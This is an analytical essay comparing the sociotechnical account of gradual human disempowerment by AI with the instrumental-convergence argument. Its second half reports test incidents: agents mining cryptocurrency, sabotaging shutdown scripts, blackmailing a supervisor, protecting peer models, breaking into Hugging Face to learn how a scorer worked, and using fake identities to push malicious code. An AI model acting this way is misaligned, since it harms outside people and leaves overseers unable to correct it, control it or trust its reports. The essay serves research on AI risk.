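A ban on long-term planners targets agents that might take power. The sociotechnical argument does not need such an agent, because in it people hand over their decisions one at a time. It has five premises:

- Agentic systems are useful, so organisations have reason to delegate work and decisions to them.
- Each delegation is too small a risk for any one organisation to refuse.
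- Much of the cost falls on outsiders.
- Organisations come to depend on the systems, which makes it harder to take decisions back.
- People then lose collective control, or power gathers with those who own the systems.

### Why organisations delegate

Chan and colleagues expect a company whose AI systems are more agentic to earn more than its competitors. Such systems need less paid human attention and can find solutions nobody specified, some better than anything a person would have thought of. Armies have a similar incentive, because if one speeds up its decisions with AI, its rivals may feel forced to follow.

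The examples from 2023 were fairly narrow. Google used reinforcement learning to control the cooling of its data centres, and Amazon applied it to supply chains. Programmers now delegate far more. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, they let the agent decide most of how to do the work but made most of the planning decisions themselves. People who choose the aim in this way keep a good deal of control. The study covers only people who had already decided to use a coding agent, so it doesn't show how many organisations delegate.

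Critics object that this premise treats adoption as inevitable, which would imply that there is little point in regulating AI or holding its developers accountable. Chan and colleagues reply that handing over power would result from human decisions, and that someone can campaign to ban a use of AI while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They accept that frequent failures could put companies off, but think hype and investment are stronger influences. The premise is only that companies have a strong incentive to delegate, so one company declining to do so would not refute it, though widespread refusal would.

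### Small risks and outside costs

Chan and colleagues note that even if collective disempowerment is a real risk, it may not be large enough to concern any single party. Suppose 100 firms can each delegate a decision to an agent. Delegating earns a firm 5 units and causes a loss of 8, spread equally over all 100 firms. The firm's own share of that loss is only 0.08, so it gains 4.92 by delegating, whatever the others do. If all of them delegate, each gains 5 and loses 8, leaving it 3 worse off than if none had.

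An agreement could prevent this. A group of firms that decides together will refuse to delegate if its share of the loss from one delegation is more than 5, which requires a group of at least 63 of the 100 firms.

Now suppose that half of each loss falls on outsiders, such as tenants or job applicants. One delegation then costs the firms 4 between them and earns 5, so even a perfectly united industry would delegate, although society loses 3 each time. If the total loss were 3 instead of 8, the firms would also delegate, but society would gain 2. The argument therefore depends on how large the losses are, which has to be established case by case.

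The objection that talk of machine agency hides human responsibility comes up again here, because it is tempting to blame the machine when many people's decisions contributed to the harm. Chan and colleagues want both to hold individual developers accountable and to change the economic incentives and company cultures that push them towards deployment. In the example, people make every decision. No single firm could have prevented the loss by refusing, but firms that lobbied against a common rule would still bear some responsibility for the loss. The objection is a good reason to describe the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute any of the premises.

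### How dependence builds

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only give advice, and concludes that it gains influence at the rate its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect this rate. A test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do changes as the user comes to trust the system.

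For example, a manager might check all of an AI adviser's answers in the first month and then check 10% fewer each month. After a year she checks 28% of them, and after two years 8%. If one answer in a hundred contains a serious mistake, she eventually misses almost all of these mistakes, even though the adviser is no less accurate than it was at the start. This can happen even if the adviser doesn't plan ahead, as long as it stays in use.

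Less checking is not always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment and does not treat deference as a problem in itself. The manager may be right to trust a good adviser, as a patient may be to trust a good doctor.

Dependence can begin before a system works well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, and the change can then become too hard to reverse.

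### Losing control together, or to a few people

Chan and colleagues are concerned about collective self-governance, a community's ability to decide together how to run its affairs. They describe two ways a community could lose it. In one, everyone loses power to AI systems. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system in a single step, or separate groups might each delegate a little more until the systems run most important functions.

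Long-term planning makes this kind of control harder to regain. Suppose an agent that manages a city's budget reduces bus services this year because it plans to sell the depot in six years. Nobody could explain the reduction from this year's accounts alone. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people's consent makes power legitimate only if they can understand why those in power make their decisions.

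In the other outcome, power becomes concentrated in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", which includes software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. Industry produces most large-scale results in machine learning, so large companies would probably profit most from more agentic systems. They could also extend their influence to work that algorithms couldn't previously do, such as running a business.

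A remedy for one outcome can make the other worse. If a government let only two trusted companies operate powerful agents, people would be less likely to lose control of the agents, but the companies would have enormous power.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues describe in more detail how people could lose control. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. If AI removes that dependence, it also weakens people's ability to steer, because a strike or a boycott has little force when nobody needs the workers or their money.

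Companies serve customers who have money, and most customers get that money by working. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI does the work, wages stop being people's main source of income. Companies that insist on close human supervision may lose to faster competitors.

People could lose influence this way while becoming richer. Suppose they direct 90 of an economy's 100 units of spending. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and they direct 200, their spending more than doubles, but their share falls from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

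Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep a harmful idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and people could later get other companies' models to imitate it with a few lines of text. The example shows only part of the mechanism, because Sydney did little harm and people made it famous.

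States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats some reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so institutions that are already strong may survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers.

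One might expect the state to protect people from the economy, or culture to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this could fail:

- Influence between these systems can also work against people. The tobacco industry used its money to change both laws and attitudes.
- A remedy in one place can create a weakness in another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.
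- The incentive to replace people exists in all three systems, so all three may weaken at the same time.

### Everyone, or everyone but a few

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own companies and other capital, and AI can invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The likely result is extreme inequality between people. In what the critic calls very rough notes, they guess that all humans losing power to aligned AI systems is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

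Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property is secure only while a state enforces it, so the owners' position would depend even more on the state. Formal ownership may also give owners little control. For example, Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it.

Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. The objection is fair. The analogy shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but not that real power can be lost without resistance.

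They also disagree about culture. The critic expects people with money to decide what AI systems produce, and thinks others will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also affects demand. The critic replies that people will own the systems that produce culture.

Much of this dispute is about whether a small elite would keep its power. Either way, most people would lose influence over the economy and the state, which would itself be a serious systemic harm.

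### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

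Her main example is set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, companies have automated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier problems would have caused this on its own.

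The formula for harm that heals can represent the mechanism. Let L be the resilience that society has lost, on a scale from 0 to 100, d the new damage each year, and c the share of existing damage that people repair each year:

L(t+1) = (1 − c)L(t) + d

Lost resilience settles at d/c. Suppose d is 5, and society collapses if lost resilience plus the size of a shock exceeds 100:

| Share of damage repaired each year | Lost resilience in the long run | Smallest shock that causes collapse |
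|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | Just over 75 |
| 10% | 50 | Just over 50 |
| 6% | 83 | About 17 |

The yearly damage is the same in every row, and only the rate of repair differs. This fits Kasirzadeh's view that accumulating disruptions reduce a society's ability to correct itself. It also means people could prevent the collapse by repairing damage faster, even if they couldn't stop AI from causing more.

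Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since trade and travel recovered.

### Would people notice and correct the drift?

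Both accounts assume that people fail to stop a process that may take decades. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that honest AI advisers could warn political and business leaders before they lose control. Only a few governments and companies would have to agree on limits, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

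Suppose two governments agree to limit what they delegate to AI, and each gains 3 a year while the agreement holds. If one breaks it, that government gains 5 that year, but the agreement then collapses and both gain only 1 a year. A government with an effective horizon longer than two years gains more by keeping the agreement, so in this case looking further ahead helps prevent harm. The calculation assumes each side can tell when the other cheats. The critic acknowledges this may be difficult, because checking another country's AI could require access to training data and code that the country wants to keep secret.

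Agents that serve their users well do not solve the problem by themselves. In the 100-firm example, an honest adviser would tell each firm that it gains 4.92 by delegating. The adviser could also warn that all the firms will lose if they all delegate, and could help negotiate a deal, but 63 firms would still have to accept it. Kulveit also asks whom a government's agents would serve. If they serve the institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the agents propose. If they serve the president personally, the president could become a dictator. The critic asks why leaders would not foresee the first outcome and change the agents' goals.

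Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would slow them, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to win protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. According to this objection, c in the resilience formula would rise as people saw the damage.

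This is a serious gap in scenarios that depend on people staying passive. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that does not. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have this leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that people can still change course. Jedlička thinks AI could divide societies into hostile camps, so he doesn't promise a peaceful correction.

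People who notice late that they have lost influence may still be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. A parliament that approves everything its AI advisers suggest has lost influence, but the loss is reversible if it can still dismiss them and hire competent people.

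### What goal-directedness adds

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this story does not fit every powerful technology, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate, and a printing press copies books that people still have to write. AI could eventually do the complex tasks as well.

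On this argument, AI might differ from the calculator in how many kinds of human work it can replace and how cheaply, whether or not it is goal-directed. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario requires no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following their own incentives are enough to produce it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and traces it from general AI capabilities to the displacement of human labour. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will probably face competition from other people working with AI assistants before they face it from autonomous agents.

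The objection therefore largely succeeds against the claim that planning is what makes these systems dangerous. Most steps need only cheap automation:

| Step | Is cheap automation enough? | What goal-directedness or planning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations delegate | Yes, for separate tasks | Goal-directed systems can take over whole jobs, including choices nobody specified |
| No single party refuses | Yes | Nothing; it depends on how the loss is shared |
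| Outsiders bear the cost | Yes | A planner can invest in new ways to gain at their expense |
| Dependence builds | Yes | Little; staying in use for a long time is enough |
| People lose leverage as workers and taxpayers | Yes, if it is broad enough | Agents can replace managers and officials too |
| People can't follow the decisions | Sometimes; speed and complexity can be enough | With long planning, no single decision reveals the plan |
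| Owners gain power | Yes | Their systems can do more kinds of work |

Goal-directedness matters most in the first step, because a company can't hand over a whole department to software that needs an instruction for every action. It also matters where an institution already rewards something harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to pursue such rewards more effectively than people do. A landlord's staff might hesitate to raise an elderly tenant's rent, but an agent that only maximises revenue would not.

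The last three premises require long-horizon planning only in some versions, such as the case of the city budget that nobody can explain from one year's decisions. A ban on long-term planners would prevent those versions, but companies could still replace most of their staff with agents that plan only for the current week.

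## What AI agents have done in tests and deployment

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that language models sometimes expressed a wish to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, but only in answers to written questions. Since then, agents with access to computers have taken resources, sabotaged shutdown scripts and broken into another company's systems without being told to.

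Such behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a final goal that it carries from one task to the next. It may be pursuing an assigned task beyond the limits its operators intended. Or it may have made an error, such as misreading its situation. The first would be the most worrying, because neither clearer instructions nor the end of the task would remove the goal.

### Unauthorised computing during ROME's training

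ROME is a programming agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces it, reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the servers used to train the agent. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty network setting. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that triggered them.

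The agent probed the internal network, opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and used processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in the task prompts or required by the tasks. The mining used up the team's computing time, cost it money and exposed it to legal risk. The harm was immediate, and it would have accumulated if the mining had continued.

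*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The term implies that the mining served some goal, but the paper doesn't identify one or explain how mining could raise the agent's reward. Mining cryptocurrency would be an unlikely way to get more computing power for the agent's programming task, because mining itself uses computing power. Trial and error during training, or imitation of mining programs in the training data, would explain the behaviour at least as well. The case is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate resource-seeking than a headline such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests.

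The match between the alerts and the logs makes an ordinary break-in unlikely. An attacker could still have manipulated the agent through text it read, or an employee could have used the agent as cover. The team says it analysed the logs statistically, but the paper doesn't report the number of incidents or the amount mined, so outsiders can't tell how common the behaviour was.

### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

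*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a controlled test in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

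When a prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explain most of this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

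| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

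The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, even saving its results or submitting them early. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a failure, and about 0.6% after 500.

In the last row, Gemini always complied after finishing the problems. A model that valued its own operation would have had as much reason to resist then as before, which suggests that Gemini had been persisting with the assigned task. It may also have misunderstood the situation. In a third of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice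 says that taking the key will end the game.

A critic in the discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. Developers can forbid this means, but they can't list every harmful means an agent might find useful. The other side answered that people can restrict a goal that comes from a prompt by adding to the prompt, which would not work for a goal the model has in every context.

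The critic is right that the argument needs only a goal, wherever the goal comes from. The tests therefore support the claim that some agents protect their operation as a means to an end, although a clear instruction was usually enough to override this tendency. The wording of the instruction still matters a great deal, because the clarified prompts from Palisade Research, which ran the original test, worked less well even in DeepMind's version. Nobody was harmed in either study, and neither gave the models a chance to do significant damage.

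Models have also resisted shutdown in tests where unclear priorities between two tasks do not explain the behavior. In an Anthropic experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), also described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage quoted in the DeepMind discussion, most of the models Anthropic tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the planned replacement had the same priorities.

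Some models' reasoning described self-preservation as critical, while other models' reasoning expressed doubt about the description of the replacement or included invented rules that permitted blackmail. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail resulted from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup. These results are better evidence of a goal beyond the assigned task than the maths tests are. But the scenario combines a deadline with a secret affair, which suggests blackmail, so a model might also be continuing the story.

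Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* adds cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, for example by inflating the other models' scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. The models often did this without any explicit incentive. Persistence with an assigned task would not explain this behaviour well, though imitation of human loyalty might. Yang's framework organises these findings but does not test which explanation is right.

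### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how it happened. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

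In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Under OpenAI's instructions, any other route counted as a failure. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. About 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against cyber misuse switched off.

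OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack gave them access to private code repositories and some database records. They first extracted data early on 11 July, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running. The harm was immediate, but stolen credentials or data can also cause harm later.

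Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a model would check their transcripts for cheating. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how this check worked. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each:

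| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they found that the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the code. The intrusion therefore involved both persistence at an assigned task and a factual error. The failure was coherent, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for days.

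Much of what the agents acquired would have been useful for almost any goal. They gained internet access through another organisation's computing environment, built tools for sharing files, and eventually gained administrator control of OpenAI's software store. This fits the prediction that agents seek widely useful resources. The agents also made early sacrifices for a later benefit, since information about the scorer would help only when an agent submitted its answer.

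Their behaviour fits the prediction about survival less well. Agents repeatedly risked or ended their own runs to gather information for others. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others were more careful. One agent considered a risky experiment during its final submission but abandoned the idea after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task.

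A single assigned task does not easily explain why an agent would help strangers to its own detriment. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some situations, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. It is unclear whether the agents had a lasting disposition to cooperate, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

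The work outlasted individual agents. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time, which then directed the work of hundreds of others. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but newly started agents had created another by the evening of 8 July. Copies of the same model in the same situation can find the same route again, so this could have happened without any goal surviving the wipe.

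Unclear instructions explain much less of the agents' behavior here than in the shutdown tests. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human in their reasoning, but none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised. These actions were small tests of ways to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found little evidence that agents were trying to evade people.

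Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes the "swarm" as ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step. This is a fair description of how such agents work, but it does not explain why the programs kept producing steps towards the same goal, so the agents could still be highly goal-directed.

### AISI's live-internet runs

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised activity in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

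Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates come from a small number of runs under unusual conditions, and one sustained effort by a single agent accounted for most of the actions.

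During a test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. But it noted that preventing harm had sometimes depended on human vigilance and that the margin was narrow.

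AISI attributes the actions to persistence with the assigned task, and its account does not require the agents to have a lasting final goal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". In some runs, a mistake in the prompt contributed by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The mistake can't explain every case, because agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had the information they needed.

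Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI is not sure when the agents treated the people they contacted as real. An agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise might deceive someone even if it is not disposed to deceive real people, but the possible damage would have been the same whatever these agents believed.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The internet thus gave the agents a memory between runs that AISI had not provided, so one run could make the next more capable.

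### Unusual tests and selective disclosure

All of these cases come from training or testing rather than ordinary commercial use. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Testers often remove safeguards to find the limits of what a model can do. Impossible tasks add pressure to look for other routes, especially when an agent has days to keep trying. The results show what agents can do under such conditions, but not how often an AI office assistant would do the same.

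The rate also depends on which agents one counts. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the Hugging Face attack took part in the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% took part in the attack. The 3.5% figure measures the risk across the whole test, while the 90% figure measures the rate among agents that had found the others.

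Disclosure also biases the record, because companies and testers publish unusual incidents and rarely report runs in which nothing happened. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), two independent testers reported such incidents on the same day in August. A cluster of reports can mean that agents have become more dangerous, that testers are looking harder, or both. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

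The company under investigation can also influence what becomes public. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information from their report, although the team says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised the terms as extremely restrictive and called for investigators with the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view and could have misled them.

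### Why slow harm would look different

These incidents unfolded over hours or days, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up over years. The nearest thing to cumulative harm in the Hugging Face case happened before the intrusion. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and on 4 July the volume of their activity caused an outage in OpenAI's software store, though the damage stayed within the company.

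None of the agents gradually made an institution dependent on them or changed a market. Their tasks gave them little reason to, because success meant finishing a maths quiz or retrieving a code. An agent that manages rents or purchasing for years has different opportunities, and these tests did not measure how it would use them.

The incidents were also discovered in ways that are more likely to catch sudden events than gradual ones. Alibaba's firewall reacted to a burst of violations, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and an outage prompted OpenAI's first investigation. An agent that raised a price slightly every week would not be noticed in any of these ways. Finding it would require monitoring whole sequences of actions, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that slow harm is rare.

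## Where the two arguments agree and where they part

Chan and colleagues write mostly about incentives and institutions, but under the heading "Harms Yet To Be Identified" they also discuss convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring money. They would find it concerning if a system sought power over people through manipulation or threats, especially if nobody had told it to.

Chan and colleagues based this on a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, in which more reinforcement learning could make a language model express such goals more often. They reason that this training plausibly makes a model more agentic, so more agentic models may express such goals more often. They call the evidence early and warn against overstating it, because expressing a goal differs from acting on it. Agents have since acted in line with such goals in tests, though mostly while pursuing an assigned task.

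The two arguments overlap on reward hacking, which the same part of the paper covers. Chan and colleagues expect that designers may knowingly deploy a system prone to reward hacking if other people will bear the harm. In that case, the system pursues the wrong objective, and the designers' incentives lead them to deploy it anyway.

### Whether slow harm reconciles the camps

People who study AI risk have long been split into two camps, safety and ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety camp to Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed advanced AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The ethics camp studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. In a 2023 interview, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did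 not consider existentially serious.

Kasirzadeh claims that her accumulative hypothesis can reconcile the camps. If many smaller disruptions can weaken a society until it collapses, someone who worries about extinction has a reason to care about surveillance and fake news now.

This gives the safety camp a reason to care about social harms, because they might contribute to a collapse, but it gives the ethics camp no new reason to worry about a superintelligent agent. The safety camp's reason also leaves out part of why social harms matter. A wrongly refused loan is bad for the borrower even if society never collapses, and a regulator who ranked harms by their contribution to extinction might ignore it.

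Kasirzadeh's distinction is also different, because she contrasts abrupt catastrophes with gradual ones, while the two arguments disagree about the cause. A patient agent could gather power over decades, and a flaw in software shared by many hospitals could do great damage in an hour. Her scenario for 2040 includes criminals and bioterrorists who use AI on purpose, which neither argument is about.

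The split is partly about values. Kasirzadeh suggests that leading figures in existential risk often hold views such as effective altruism or longtermism, which some ethics researchers find problematic or irrelevant. Explaining how harms accumulate can't settle that disagreement or determine which harm a funder with a fixed budget should work on first.

She proposes different remedies for the two kinds of risk. For abrupt catastrophes, she proposes central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For gradual ones, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do. Her tiered framework would run both at once, which would be useful because the two camps could work side by side, but it would not reconcile them.

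### What each argument needs

| Question | Instrumental-convergence argument | Sociotechnical argument |
|---|---|---|
| What does it study? | One agent and its goal | Many systems, with the people and institutions that use them |
| How much goal-directedness and capability does it need? | A lasting goal, a long planning horizon and the ability to overcome resistance | Cheap automation that is good enough to replace people |
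| Must the system's goal be wrong? | Yes, and badly wrong | No |
| Who is harmed? | The operator, and possibly everyone | Outsiders, workers and citizens; owners may gain |
| How fast? | Possibly within days, once the agent is able | Usually over years |
| What counts as evidence? | Agents with different goals seek the same means, even when told not to | People lose choices or bear costs, whatever the agents' goals |
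| Which remedies follow? | Better training, reliable shutdown, a ban on some agents | Liability, limits on use, competition rules, support for those who lose |

Most of these differences follow from the first. If one agent causes the harm by pursuing its goal, the goal must be faulty, and Thorstad points out that a small fault would not be enough to cause it. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

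The sociotechnical argument does not require a system with a wrong goal, and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require any single breakthrough in AI. Even a far more capable system could be dangerous without a wrong goal. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) cites Friederich's argument that artificial general intelligence that reliably obeys its operators could still be catastrophic, by concentrating power.

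The two arguments also have different implications for whom to trust with prevention. A company has its own reasons to fix an agent that might turn on it, although it would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe, but it has much less reason to fix one that makes it richer at other people's expense.

Evidence for one argument is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) explains that a harmful outcome alone does not establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. If people decide what a system was supposed to do only after harm occurs, they can call almost any harm unintended. He recommends setting the standard in advance, just as negligence law judges an act by what someone could have known at the time. Higher rents are therefore no evidence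 that rent-setting software has a wrong goal, and proof that the software does what its owner wants would not rule out harm to tenants.

### Two senses of acquiring resources

According to both arguments, AI systems will acquire resources, but "acquire" has a different meaning in each. In the instrumental-convergence argument, an agent obtains money, computing power or access as a means to its own goal, while in the sociotechnical argument, control passes to systems and their owners through ordinary use.

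Suppose a hospital group lets an AI purchasing agent spend €1 million a year. The agent does well, and two years later the group raises the limit to €50 million. Control over another €49 million a year has passed from human buyers to the agent, and the company that supplies the agent has gained bargaining power. But the agent did not acquire this control as a means to its goal unless it acted to get the higher limit, for example by exaggerating its savings.

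One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the supplier replaces the agent with one that has a harmless goal. If the old agent was seeking money for itself, that stops. But the hospitals depend on the supplier as much as before, because their contracts and staff routines still rely on it.

Evidence for one argument is not necessarily evidence for the other. If agents placed 60% of a city's wholesale orders, they would have a lot of control, but that would not be evidence that any of them had sought it. Conversely, the ROME agent mined cryptocurrency even though no one had come to depend on it.

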